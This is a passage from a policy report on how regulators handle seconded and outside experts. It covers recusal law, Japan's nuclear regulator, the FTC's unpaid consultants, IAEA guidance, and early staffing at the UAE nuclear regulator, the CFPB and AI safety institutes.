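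Britain's Business Appointment Rules restrict the jobs that officials take after leaving government. A review of the rules was told that they would be unenforceable without criminal sanctions. According to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, the review recommended exploring sanctions, including some against the new employers, but warned that legally enforceable rules could deter talented people from joining. A regulator at least has an agreement with a secondee's next employer, so it can write the restriction into that agreement and refuse further secondees from a company that breaks it.

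### Recusal from rules that cover a whole industry

Recusal is simple when a regulator is investigating the company a secondee came from, but much harder when it is writing a rule for the whole industry.

In US federal agencies, section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts of interest, applies to anyone who takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 208 Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest* lists recommendations, advice and investigation alongside decisions, so an engineer who only drafts a rule also takes part in it. The section also counts the financial interests of an employee's spouse, minor children and outside employer. If a secondee is still on a company's staff, the company's interests therefore count as hers even if she owns none of its shares.

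The law applies even without proof of bias. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* explains the concern that a personal stake could influence an official's judgement "even subtly or unconsciously".

The scope of section 208 depends on the term "particular matter". In 1978 the Office of Legal Counsel applied the term to any discrete or identifiable decision, including rulemaking, even if the decision had a rather broad impact. After ethics officials told an agency that the section covered rulemaking and general policy discussions with a direct and predictable effect on an employee's finances, the agency asked the office to review its 1978 opinion.

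The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes a middle category, the "particular matter of general applicability", which focuses on a discrete and identifiable class of people or companies but doesn't involve specific parties. A rule for the makers of one kind of product falls into this category. A licence application does not, because it involves a specific party, and a broad policy for the whole economy normally falls outside the section altogether. *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (Office of Government Ethics, 2014) tells officials to ask first how narrow the focus is, and then whether the affected group is distinct from the general population.

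A safety rule for six AI developers would almost certainly count as a particular matter. The Office of Government Ethics' *Particular Matters for Purposes of 18 U.S.C. § 208* (2006) treats even preliminary, informal discussions of possible changes to industry-specific standards as particular matters. The bar would therefore apply to a conversation in which a secondee suggested a threshold, even if she left the room before the vote.

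### How much work recusal leaves

Suppose a regulator oversees six developers. Rules for all six take up 60% of its work, and cases about single companies take up the other 40%, divided equally among the six. Each developer's cases then account for about 6.7% of the regulator's work.

If 40% of the regulator's work is cases split evenly among six developers, and the rest is general rules, a secondee from one developer who has to stand aside from both her employer's cases and the general rules can do only a third of the work (0.4 × 5/6). If she had to stand aside only from her employer's cases, she could do 93%.

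| Secondee | Cases about her own developer (6.7%) | Cases about the other five (33.3%) | Rules for all six (60%) | Share of work available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer, full recusal | No | Yes | No | 33% |
| Developer's engineer, recusal from her employer's cases only | No | Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Professor on leave, no ties to any developer | No such cases | Yes, and the sixth developer's too | Yes | 100% |
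| Professor on leave who owns shares in one developer | No | Yes | No | 33% |

If the regulator pays the engineer's full salary for a third of a job, each usable hour costs three times as much. Borrowing one engineer from each of the six developers would not solve the problem either, because the regulator would have five people available for every case but none for the general rules.

The loss is greater in the first months, when the regulator has few cases and many rules to write. If general rules took up 90% of the work, the same engineer could do only 0.1 × 5/6, or about 8%, of the work, which is less than two working days a month.

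The 60% she cannot work on includes the reporting form and its threshold, which are probably why the regulator wanted her. The regulator can still get much of her knowledge by asking her employer to send her to a technical meeting as the company's representative. She could explain to the regulator, other companies and critics what the monitoring systems record, and the regulator would publish a note of what she said. The regulator would have to write the draft itself, but everyone would know that she represented her employer's interests.

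Federal ethics regulations are less strict for academics. An employee on leave from a university may work on a general matter that affects the university's finances, as long as it does not affect that university in a special or distinct way. For example, a professor on leave could normally help write a rule for all developers that also affected universities that train AI models. The exemption would not cover her if hers were the only university the rule affected in practice.

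The exemption covers only the university's interest. A professor who owns shares in a developer or is negotiating for a job there still has her own conflict of interest.

An agency can waive section 208 in writing if it finds the interest too small to affect the employee's work. A waiver may help someone with a small shareholding in a large, diversified company, but it would be hard to justify for a secondee whose employer is one of only six companies that must obey the regulator's rule.

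Regulators outside the US federal government can choose a narrower conflict-of-interest rule and keep 93% of the engineer's time. They would then rely on other safeguards for her work on the general rules, where her employer may have the most to gain.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before and after 2012

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, Japan chose the strictest safeguard in the table, a bar on return. It prohibited officials from going back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power.

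*The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, published by an agency of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, acknowledges that until 2011 the ministry was responsible for both an organisation that promoted nuclear power and one that regulated it. An official inspecting reactors could expect a later post in an office that promoted building more of them, and the ministry would decide on career advancement in both jobs.

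After the Fukushima accident, critics and investigators blamed the regulators as well as the company that ran the plant. Katsuta and Suzuki (2020), in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, count the failure of the regulatory system among the main causes. Mitsuta (2026), in *劣化する原子力規制* ("Nuclear regulation in decline"), a presentation for the environmental group FoE Japan, identifies regulatory capture as the lesson of the accident. Mitsuta argues that the power companies had captured both the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission, and that neither could impose the necessary safety rules.

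The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, an official inquiry, recommended a regulator whose chain of command, authority and working processes would be independent of both the plant operators and the government bodies that promote nuclear power. These are different sources of pressure, because an official can be free of the government bodies and still depend on the operators for information or a job.

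Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 as a commission with a legal status meant to keep it independent of ministers. It combined the main regulatory functions in one body. The law that created it also introduced what officials call the "no-return rule", which bars both junior and senior staff of the authority's secretariat from transferring to government bodies responsible for promoting nuclear power.

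For the first five years, the law allowed exceptions when an employee's motivation, aptitude or similar circumstances gave a compelling reason for a transfer. Officials whom the government had moved into the new body might therefore be able to leave if the work did not suit them. But the exceptions also weakened the rule while the authority was writing its new standards, because an official who hoped for one still had a reason to stay on good terms with the old ministry.

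Under the rule, an official from the energy ministry who joins the new regulator cannot go back, so a temporary posting becomes a career choice. The regulator gains staff whose promotion doesn't depend on another employer, but loses anyone who would have come for only two years. A regulator that applied the rule to every organisation that lends it staff would have no secondees, because secondees are expected to return to their employers.

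### The returns that Japan's rule does not prevent

Private companies can still lend staff to the authority. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, examined government records of these loans. Its *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) reports that the number of private-sector secondees has risen significantly since 2012, although they are still not a large part of the authority's workforce of 1,064. Some came from regulated companies and their subcontractors. They worked in research, but also in regional offices and the departments that handle regulation and licensing.

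The growth extends beyond the nuclear regulator. The Cabinet Secretariat's *民間から国への職員の受入状況* (2026) records 5,720 people from the private sector on fixed-term postings in the Japanese government in October 2025, up from 4,490 in 2021. Companies and similar bodies supplied 3,790 of the 2025 total.

These secondees may not work on matters involving the company that sent them, or hold a post in which they could grant it a licence or approval. In the example of the six developers, this restriction would still let a secondee do about 93% of the work. The rule prevents the most obvious favour but does little about shared outlook, or about general standards that could benefit all the operators. CNIC considers it highly unusual for an authority that is supposed to be strict and transparent to place such people in its licensing department at all. The group does not identify a decision that a secondee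 changed.

The rule against transfers to promoting bodies did not stop research bodies from taking back their staff either. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *再就職等規制違反行為に関する件について* (2017), a notice about a breach of job-seeking rules, concerns a researcher whom a national research organisation lent to the authority for two years from April 2016. The two organisations agreed that the researcher would return early.

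In March 2017 the research organisation told the researcher to enter an open competition for a full-time post there. The researcher sent in a CV, which broke the law on job-seeking by public employees. The organisation could have waited and let the researcher take the examination after returning from secondment. The authority cautioned the researcher and promised to coordinate more closely with the organisations that second people to it, and to explain the rules better to its staff.

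In this case, the lender was following its usual procedure for promoting someone from a part-time to a full-time post and did not allow for its employee's temporary role as a public official. Nobody seems to have been trying to influence a nuclear decision. A lender's annual promotion round could create the same conflict of interest for other hosts unless the loan agreement explains how to handle promotions.

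### Whether Japan's regulator became more independent

The no-return rule controls where officials work after they leave the regulator, but they can still deal with the promoting ministry before they leave. In 2022 the government wanted to let reactors run longer, and the energy agency asked the authority to consider a change in the law.

*原子力規制庁の運転期間延長事前検討の分析* (Matsukubo, 2022), an analysis for CNIC of whistleblower documents, describes advance work by the authority's secretariat on extending reactor operating periods. According to the official account, the commissioners decided on 28 September to invite the energy agency to a meeting, heard its plans on 5 October and then told their own staff to study the change.

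If that is right, officials from the two bodies may have shaped the options before the commissioners discussed them in public. A bar on transfers would not have prevented this, but a public record of contacts between the regulator and the ministry would have let outsiders check when the work began.

Mitsuta goes further and accuses the authority of being strict only in appearance. According to the presentation, the authority met repeatedly with ATENA, an industry association, but not with critical experts or citizens' groups. Mitsuta also repeats a citizens' group's claim that the authority assessed the ageing of the Takahama 1 reactor without checking the original data from samples used to monitor the reactor vessel. After the accident, Parliament had limited reactor lifetimes to 40 years, with extensions as a rare exception. The authority then approved one extension after another, and the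 limit was later removed from the reactor safety law.

These criticisms are serious, but they come from opponents of nuclear power and provide little evidence about whether the no-return rule works. A regulator could approve extensions because it is captured, because the reactors meet its standards or because the government has changed its energy policy. Testing the rule would require comparing decisions by officials who could return to a body that promotes nuclear power with decisions by officials who could not. The five-year exception might have allowed that comparison if the authority had recorded which officials hoped to use it.

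Less is known about the rule's effect on recruitment. A national report by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority lists attracting competent and experienced staff among the challenges an international review identified. The no-return rule may have made this harder by limiting officials' later career choices. But nuclear regulators everywhere compete with industry for a small group of specialists, so Japan might have had the same difficulty without the rule.

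Before the accident, the Japanese regulator's staff could return to the ministries that promoted nuclear power, which was an obvious weakness. The reform barred this, but the number of staff with jobs waiting for them in private companies grew. The best-supported lesson from Japan is that a regulator that bars one kind of return should also check whether it is beginning to rely on staff who will return somewhere else.

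### Unpaid experts at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, had many of the usual ethics safeguards when it brought in unpaid outside experts, but it defined their jobs less carefully.

The commission began using these experts late in the first Trump administration and expanded the practice in 2021 under a new chair, Lina Khan, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022). The FTC appointed them individually rather than borrowing them from employers, so they were not secondees, but it used them for the same reason. Many of the nine were technologists with knowledge of AI and computing that the commission lacked.

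The outside experts at the Federal Trade Commission wrote memos, advised staff and leaders, planned briefings and summarised technical research for the teams working on cases. They could question engineers at companies under investigation directly, and point out trends that might lead to enforcement. Most worked in or with the Office of Policy Planning, which helps develop the commission's long-term policy. Two, John Kwoka and Spencer Waller, directly advised the chair, Lina Khan.

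The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the FTC's Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022) examined whether the commission followed federal and internal rules when hiring and overseeing these consultants and experts. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) summarises the two main findings: the programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls, and the commission identified, recruited and selected experts without uniformity or transparency across the agency. This left it "vulnerable to a variety of risks".

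The auditors recommended three changes:

1. The commission should document each expert's scope of work, including permitted and prohibited activities, and discuss it with candidates before they start.
2. Each expert should have an individual agreement that sets out their role and its restrictions.
3. The commission should record why it needs each position and standardise how it recruits and selects people.

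Khan answered questions from senators about the audit in a letter. The FTC had required every expert to file a confidential financial disclosure, and its ethics lawyers had given each of them tailored advice on conflicts and outside work. The experts also received ethics training every year, signed non-disclosure agreements and used the commission's own computers. When they left, they had to certify that they had returned its documents. These controls dealt reasonably well with financial ties and with inside knowledge held in documents.

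The rules were weakest at separating advice from policymaking. The inspector general thought the wording of several appointment papers came close to giving the experts policy work reserved for federal employees. Khan replied that the experts had only advised, under the supervision of permanent managers, and that the commissioners collectively decided general policy. The commission amended the descriptions of the experts' duties to state that they would support policy development but not determine policy.

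Khan's answer is sound on formal authority. But the federal guidance on contractors that she quoted is stricter and rules out outside work that is "so close to a final agency product as to effectively preempt" the officials' decision. An official's signature is not enough if the official had no real opportunity to change the draft. The guidance recommends carefully describing the outsider's duties and having an employee oversee the work. The missing scope-of-work documents therefore mattered even though the experts had no vote.

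Senators and the FTC disagreed even about the number of experts. The senators believed that 14 unpaid consultants worked in the Office of Policy Planning. The FTC replied that the 14 included three people on loan from other federal agencies, one on a federal management fellowship and one borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A single list of each person's lender, duties and supervisor would have settled the question quickly, and a new regulator could maintain one in little time.

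The FTC also recruited informally, approaching people it already knew had the right expertise instead of advertising the positions. This is quick, and a specialist field may have few suitable candidates. But political opponents could suggest that the chair had chosen allies, and the commission had no standard selection record to answer them with. *More Republicans Question FTC's Use Of Unpaid Consultants* (Koenig, 2022) reported that Republican members of the House oversight committee joined the criticism in October 2022.

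The FTC promised to revise its manual, describe permitted and prohibited work, and standardise how it recruited and managed experts. Its Office of Inspector General has since closed the recommendations on individual agreements and on documenting scope of work. Another recommendation, which is redacted, is listed as open under the same audit title. Closing a recommendation usually means that the auditors accept the action taken, which is weaker evidence than a second audit of what experts do under the new rules.

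The inspector general's summary does not report that any expert used the position to help an outside employer. The audit is more useful as a warning about sequence, because the FTC took on the experts first and properly defined the limits of their work only after an auditor objected.

### Codes of conduct that cover secondees

Several years earlier, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethical standards, had recommended a simple way to avoid part of this problem. For *Striking the Balance*, its 2016 report on regulators, the committee surveyed more than 70 of them and held 26 interviews.

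Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog urges regulators to manage 'revolving door' properly* reports that fewer than a third of regulators had policies for people moving between the regulator and the industry it oversees. The watchdog advised that a regulator's code of conduct should cover everyone who works there, including contractors, consultants, non-executive board members and secondees. Otherwise, a secondee could do the same work as a permanent official while following only her employer's code, which her employer wrote for its own purposes.

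The committee also wanted revolving-door policies to apply to staff at every level. This suits a new regulator, where a junior engineer may draft the definition that decides which companies must report. The committee recommended considering ways to keep recruits out of regulating their recent employers, and telling people on appointment about restrictions on later jobs. For people leaving, it suggested a ban on disclosing confidential information, limits on contact with the regulator, and gardening leave, during which someone stays on the payroll but does not work.

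The Committee on Standards in Public Life believed that regulators could adopt most of its advice without a change in the law. A new regulator could therefore have a code in force before its first secondee arrives.

A regulator's code of conduct is harder to enforce against secondees because another organisation employs them. The regulator can end a secondment, but normally only the employer can discipline or dismiss the secondee, and it may see no reason to punish conduct that benefited it. The regulator can reduce this problem by having the employer sign the code as part of the secondment agreement and promise to investigate breaches, including any discovered after the secondee returns.

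## Replacing borrowed experts with permanent staff

When a secondee returns to her employer, the regulator still has to apply the rules she drafted, explain them to companies and perhaps defend them in court. A permanent official must be able to do this without her. To prepare him, the regulator pairs him with the secondee for long enough to learn the work, records the reasons for technical choices, and tests whether he can defend the work alone. None of these steps works if the regulator hires him too late.

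### The handover step by step

Pairing a permanent official with a secondee works best when it starts with the first draft. The official goes to the secondee's meetings, reads the same data and writes part of the text. On a form for reporting failures, the official might define an outage while the seconded engineer works on the threshold for reporting one, and each could then check the other's part. If the official's post is vacant, a manager may ask someone else to stand in, perhaps a lawyer with three other projects. The lawyer can approve the engineer's drafts but is unlikely to learn how to write later ones.

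Even well-qualified recruits need time before they can work unsupervised. According to the IAEA, established regulators can generally hire people with the right degrees and work experience, but these recruits rarely know how to regulate unless they come from another regulator. The IAEA advises giving new staff only limited tasks, under supervision, until they have finished their initial training and someone has evaluated their performance. In a new regulator, the secondee may be the only person who can supervise the technical work. The longer the permanent post stays vacant, the less time she has to train the person who fills it.

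The regulator should record the reasons for a threshold along with the number itself. Suppose the engineer studied 400 outages in company logs and found that a ten-hour threshold would have caught 60 and a five-hour threshold 140. If the regulator chose ten hours, the file should contain the logs, the calculation, the objections people raised and the reason the regulator was willing to miss the other 80. It should also state what evidence would justify changing the threshold. Without a counterpart to ask questions, the engineer may leave out what seems obvious to her.

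The IAEA wants regulators, early in their development, to set up interviews, reports, databases and other ways of keeping what their staff know, with special attention to experienced people who are leaving. A regulator with secondees should not leave this until their last week, because the organisation that lent them may recall them at short notice.

Suppose a secondment lasts 12 months, recruiting a permanent replacement takes six, and the new official needs three months of supervised training followed by three months of joint work with the seconded expert. The regulator would then have to start recruiting as soon as the secondment begins.

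| When recruitment begins | When the official starts | Time with the secondee |
|---|---|---|
| Start of month 1 | Start of month 7 | Six months, enough for training and joint work |
| Start of month 4 | Start of month 10 | Three months, enough for training only |
| Start of month 7 | Start of month 13 | None, because she has just left |

On these assumptions, the regulator has to advertise the permanent job on the day the secondee arrives. Extending the secondment helps only if recruitment is already under way, and it prolongs her employer's access to the regulator. Paying two people for one job for six months is an obvious target for cuts. The IAEA warns that short-term needs often create pressure to reduce or delay training.

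For the test, the official explains the rule to a sceptical audience while the secondee is out of the room. One colleague plays a company's lawyer and asks why the threshold is not 20 hours, and another plays a critic and asks why it is not five. The official then gets a case that the notes do not cover, such as two nine-hour outages on consecutive days, and has to decide whether they count as one. Someone from another regulator could help judge his answers. The test should happen at least a month before the secondee leaves, so that she has time to fill any gaps it exposes.

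If the regulator has no permanent official whose knowledge it can test before the secondee leaves, the first real test will be a dispute with a company. The regulator may then have to ask its former secondee for an explanation, and she may be working for that company.

Nobody has compared regulators that follow these steps with regulators that don't. The IAEA's recommendations on training and records are based on its member states' agreement and experience, so they are a reasonable starting point but not proof that a handover will work.

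### What a nuclear regulator may leave to outsiders

The fullest guidance on dividing work between a regulator and its outside experts comes from the nuclear industry. The IAEA published *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (GSG-4) in February 2013 and replaced it in 2018 with a broader guide, GSG-12, which keeps much of the same advice in an appendix.

The two guides let outsiders do a surprisingly wide range of work.

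| Area | What an outside expert may do | What the regulator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and guidance | Help to develop policy, regulations and guidance | The decision on whether and how to use the advice |
| Licensing | Review designs, analyse safety and verify results | The licensing decision and a record of its basis |
| Inspection | Test, measure and, where national rules allow, provide inspection services | Anything a company could take as an official request or requirement |
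| Emergencies | Advise and support the response | The capacity to perform its own role at all times |
| Finding more experts | Help the regulator work out what it needs and who could supply it | The choice of expert and the check for conflicts of interest |

Under the guidance, a regulator can outsource work but should decide for itself how to use the results, however technical the subject is. It could outsource an entire safety calculation, as long as it remained an intelligent customer, able to specify the calculation and judge the result.

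GSG-4 adds that the regulator should have criteria for accepting the advice, and that the expert should deliver a detailed report on the methods, results and basis of the work so that staff can check it. The IAEA also tells staff not to influence the expert's conclusions inappropriately. This matters for secondees because a manager who directs their daily work can easily press them for a convenient answer.

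An expert's contact with regulated companies needs limits too. Someone from the regulator should normally supervise it. If the expert contacts a company alone, the regulator should define the purpose in advance, tell the company how far the contact may go, and get a prompt account of what happened. Otherwise, a seconded engineer who phones a former colleague to ask about a log file could leave the company believing that the regulator had asked it to change the file.

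The IAEA accepts that in a narrow field every suitable expert may have links to the industry. In that case, the regulator should monitor the task closely and check the advice for bias. That takes someone who can recognise the bias, which is another reason to hire the permanent counterpart early. If the regulator cannot confirm that an expert organisation has proper safeguards, it should get another opinion.

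GSG-4 suggests that the regulator in a country starting a nuclear programme form a partnership with one outside organisation that helps it find and assess others. This could save months, but the partner would gain influence over which of its competitors get work, so the regulator would be wise to bar it from bidding for contracts it helps to design.

In its 2013 guide, the IAEA asked the outside expert to keep records that would let others trace and audit the advice, including the data, models and uncertainties behind any calculation. In its 2018 guide, it told the regulator to keep these records. The later version makes handover safer, because a regulator that leaves the working files with the expert may lose them when the expert goes.

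Both guides define outside experts as people who are not part of the regulator, so their advice on tenders and contracts fits secondees poorly, though their limits on decisions, company contacts and conflicts of interest still fit well.

Under GSG-12, a regulator should have enough staff to run its system without depending on outside help being immediately available. A new regulator could hardly do this in its first week, and the IAEA recognises that it may need "considerable reliance on external support for building competence". "Building competence" describes outsiders who teach the regulator's staff. A regulator is not building competence if its secondees do all the work while its permanent posts stay empty.

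### The nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates was preparing to build its first nuclear power plant when it created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) on 23 September 2009. Three months later, the state nuclear company chose a team led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors.

FANR had to make decisions almost at once. In February 2010, five months after it was founded, it licensed the company to select a site, and in July it licensed site preparation and limited construction work. It received the application for the full construction licence on 27 December 2010, 15 months after its founding. FANR also took over supervising radiation sources in medicine and industry, a job that an earlier law had divided among five regulators.

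FANR saved time by adapting rules written elsewhere. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), FANR drew heavily on international guidance, particularly from the IAEA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The choice of a Korean reactor design made this much easier because Korean rules resembled American ones.

Adopting a tested rulebook leaves borrowed experts fewer technical choices to make, but the regulator still needs to understand the choices behind the rules. The people who know why an American limit has a particular value are mostly in the United States, so officials in Abu Dhabi would need either the original reasoning or someone who could reconstruct it.

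The review team of 13 senior regulators from 12 countries, supported by IAEA staff, spent ten days with FANR in December 2011. According to the IAEA's announcement afterwards, the team leader was "impressed by the speed" with which the country had set up its regulator. The reviewers were satisfied that FANR could support the activities it then regulated and its plans for later ones.

The team also considered long-term national competence important. It advised that FANR and related organisations should consider targets for developing Emirati staff with the skills and experience to assure safety in all circumstances. This suggests that the country still depended substantially on foreign expertise. The team noted that every country with a nuclear industry has to work at sustaining competence, but the Emirates was trying to build it while assessing its first reactors.

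A later mission checked FANR's response to the 2011 findings, and the IAEA reported that FANR had addressed 43 of the 48. Another team visited from 24 June to 1 July 2018 to review the country's preparations for operating its first reactor. The IAEA said the team found the country well focused, with some work left to do. In 2011, the plan was for that reactor to supply electricity in 2017.

These visits are valuable outside checks, but in a disclaimer to its *Mission Report on the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2018), the IAEA warns readers not to take the findings as an endorsement of a country's infrastructure or a confirmation that it is adequate. Closing 43 findings also gives an outsider little evidence of whether FANR's permanent staff could defend a licensing decision without help.

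FANR was still working on passing on knowledge long after it issued its first licences. Gulf Today's *FANR shows UAE's leadership in nuclear knowledge management* (2025) reports that IAEA experts returned to follow up a 2014 visit on the subject. One of their topics was the transfer of tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down.

Aletihad (2026) reported that FANR had 245 staff by March 2026. About 194 (79%) were Emirati, and about 141 of those Emiratis (73%) worked in technical roles. The remaining staff, about 51 people, were foreign. FANR had also qualified more than 90 inspectors since it began.

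These are good signs that national staff now do much of the technical work, more than 16 years after the regulator was founded. But nationality is an imperfect measure of a handover, since a foreign engineer may be a permanent employee with a decade of experience at FANR and an Emirati may be a new hire. The staff figures also exclude contracted technical firms, so a regulator could raise its national share while contracting out more of its analysis.

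### The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees how American banks and lenders treat consumers, had a year to prepare. The law that created it took effect on 21 July 2010, and the Treasury chose 21 July 2011 as the date for the bureau to take over powers from seven existing agencies. Until then, a team at the Treasury built the organisation, and Elizabeth Warren led that team from September 2010.

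Part of that team was on loan from other federal and state agencies. In a letter to members of Congress on 10 January, Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board, passed on the Treasury's list of senior people working on the new bureau. The list included these secondees but did not identify them. The Treasury also could not identify staff at other agencies who were helping without a formal loan. The Federal Reserve Board separately named 24 senior people who had worked on matters such as staff transfers, pensions and computer security.

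A list that does not separate secondees from permanent staff is a poor basis for a handover, because it does not show whose work will need a new owner. The Treasury's records of who held authority were equally thin. Its secretary had delegated his interim powers over the bureau to Warren and other officials, but no document recorded this apart from standing orders and an agreement on funding. The Treasury's general counsel said the law did not require one. Even so, an official who inherited an early decision might have struggled to establish who had the authority to make it.

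In January the team had not decided who would analyse how new rules affected the cost of credit for small businesses. The duty to do this analysis would begin only in July, and the Treasury planned no rules before then, so the team was not in breach and had about six months to find someone.

The Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General reviewed the bureau again shortly before it took over its powers. In their *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities*, dated 15 July 2011, they judged its plans appropriate but cautioned that success would depend partly on how well the bureau carried them out.

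| Measure | Position in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| Associate directors or equivalent | 4 of 6 in post |
| Assistant directors or equivalent | 19 of 35 in post |
| Transfers offered to staff of other regulators | 349 |
| Transfers accepted so far | 172 |
| Staff planned by the end of 2012 | More than 1,200 |

All six leadership posts in the division for research, markets and regulations were filled, but only one of seven in external affairs was. The people who would direct the writing of rules were therefore in place before the bureau could issue any. This order is sensible for a new regulator, since a late start does less harm in a press office than in a rule-writing team.

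The post of assistant director for the consumer response centre was also vacant, and the centre would not be fully working on opening day. It would handle credit card complaints and refer people with other complaints to existing regulators while it expanded over the following year. The vacancy may have contributed to the slow start, but phasing the work was also a reasonable way to avoid promising more than the staff could do.

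The CFPB borrowed systems as well as people. It planned to store supervisory information on a system from the Office of Thrift Supervision, one of the agencies losing powers to the CFPB, until it had its own system. The Treasury provided email and accounting, and the Federal Reserve Board helped develop training for examiners. New examiners would spend two weeks on orientation and interpersonal skills, then two weeks on practice cases.

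The bureau relied heavily on transfers to build its permanent workforce. HousingWire's *CFPB prepares bank examination process* reported that more than 100 staff would begin examining 111 large institutions, and that many of the examiners were coming from other agencies. An examiner who transfers brings her knowledge of banks to the new regulator for good, so no one has to take over from her after a year or two.

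Staff can still decline a transfer. By 30 June, 172 of the 349 people with offers from the CFPB had accepted (49%), and the bureau was waiting for more replies. Transfers also require another public body that already does similar work. The CFPB took over existing lending laws and the teams that enforced them, but a regulator for a new technology may find no such team.

The CFPB also lacked a Senate-confirmed director, and without one it could not use many of its new powers, including much of its authority over nonbank lenders. The inspectors general examined the bureau's plans rather than its performance, and did not assess its overall internal controls. Their review is good evidence that the bureau was well organised for its opening, but it provides little evidence of how the permanent staff coped once the secondments ended.

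### When long-term outside support makes sense

Some regulators should not try to replace every outside expert. The IAEA accepts permanent outsourcing for some activities, such as complex, specialised or infrequent ones. A small country may not have the necessary experts, so its regulator may have to look abroad.

Suppose a regulator that oversees one power station needs a geologist for 15 days a year. A full-time geologist who worked 220 days a year would spend about 7% of them on geology. The geologist would have to do other work the rest of the time, and their skills might fade from lack of use. An arrangement with a university or a foreign regulator would probably provide better advice for less money.

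Permanent staff make more sense when the expertise is part of the regulator's routine work. An AI regulator that has to judge safety tests every week would have enough work for a permanent specialist, even if that specialist were hard to recruit. If the shortage forced it to rely on outside support for a long time, it would need to keep looking for ways to end that reliance.

A regulator may be short of experts because the country has few of them. If only three people there understand a technology, sharing them is sensible. But the regulator may instead be short because it pays badly, offers little status or has an inconvenient office, all of which the IAEA counts among the factors that affect recruitment. If ten suitable people live nearby and none will take the job at the advertised salary, a permanent contract with a consultancy may cost more than raising the salary.

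Some countries have a separate technical organisation that commits part of its resources to supporting the regulator over the long term. The IAEA expects such an organisation to keep training its people and to take part in research, because its knowledge can go out of date too. Under GSG-12, the regulator can also send its own staff on secondment to another regulator to learn, which gradually reduces the need for outside help.

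### What the two cases share

FANR and the CFPB operated in very different fields, but several conditions helped both of them:

- Neither had to invent all its rules. FANR adapted international and American ones, and the CFPB inherited consumer laws from other agencies.
- Both could take their work in stages. FANR licensed a site before it considered full construction, and the CFPB started with complaints about one product.
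- Both had firm financial or political backing. The Emirati government had committed itself to nuclear safety for the long term, and the CFPB drew its money from the Federal Reserve, from which it had requested more than $135 million by June 2011.
- Outsiders examined both while they were still growing, and looked at staffing as well as rules.

A long preparation period does not guarantee the same result. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission had about 18 months to prepare but opened with only 40% of its directors. The CFPB had 54% of its assistant directors in post a month before its transfer date. The gap is too small to explain why the commission drew harsh criticism and the bureau a favourable review, particularly as critics judged the commission after it opened and the inspectors general judged the bureau before its transfer date.

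Successful cases are also more likely to have been written up. The IAEA reviewed FANR at the government's request, and a government that doubts its regulator has less reason to invite 13 foreign experts to inspect it. This bias is less likely to affect the CFPB's reviews, since its inspectors general had a legal duty to oversee it. But a regulator that never replaced its secondees may leave little record of what went wrong, because the secondees who could describe it have gone back to their employers and their permanent successors were never hired.

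## How AI oversight bodies have found technical staff

Since 2023, four public bodies that test or regulate advanced AI have recruited from the same small group of specialists. They have mostly hired people outright or worked with outside advisers and partners. Accounts of their staffing name only two experts who clearly came on secondment, both to Britain's AI taskforce.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre examine models that developers agree to share, while the EU's AI Office and New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) apply laws. A testing body can staff itself largely with researchers, but a regulator also needs investigators, lawyers and someone who can defend a technical decision when a company challenges it.

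| | Britain | EU | US Commerce Department | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Tests models by agreement | Can demand information and access to models, and impose fines | Tests models by agreement | Registers large developers and receives their safety reports |
| First technical staff | One researcher, in post before the taskforce's chair | 27 technology specialists, from two recruitment rounds in 2024 | A head of AI safety, within about three months | Existing staff of the state's financial regulator |
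| Pay | Above normal civil service rates | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nationality | Nearly any, for many technical jobs | EU citizens only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Known turnover | Two early research leaders within months; the chief technology officer in 2026 | At least two people to the British institute in 2025 | A director after three months | Too early to tell |

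### Britain's taskforce and institute

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the British government's new AI taskforce, its host department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who had worked on frontier AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Frontier AI Taskforce said in its first progress report that its researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, others at non-profit safety organisations.

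The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). More than a year ago, in August 2025, it said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

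These people and organisations worked with the institute on very different terms.

| Arrangement | Who |
|---|---|
| Secondment | Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit |
| Hired after leaving a company | Jade Leung, from OpenAI; Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind |
| Joined while keeping a university post | Yarin Gal, Oxford |
| Basis not stated | David Krueger, Cambridge; Chris Summerfield, Oxford; Rumman Chowdhury, Humane Intelligence |
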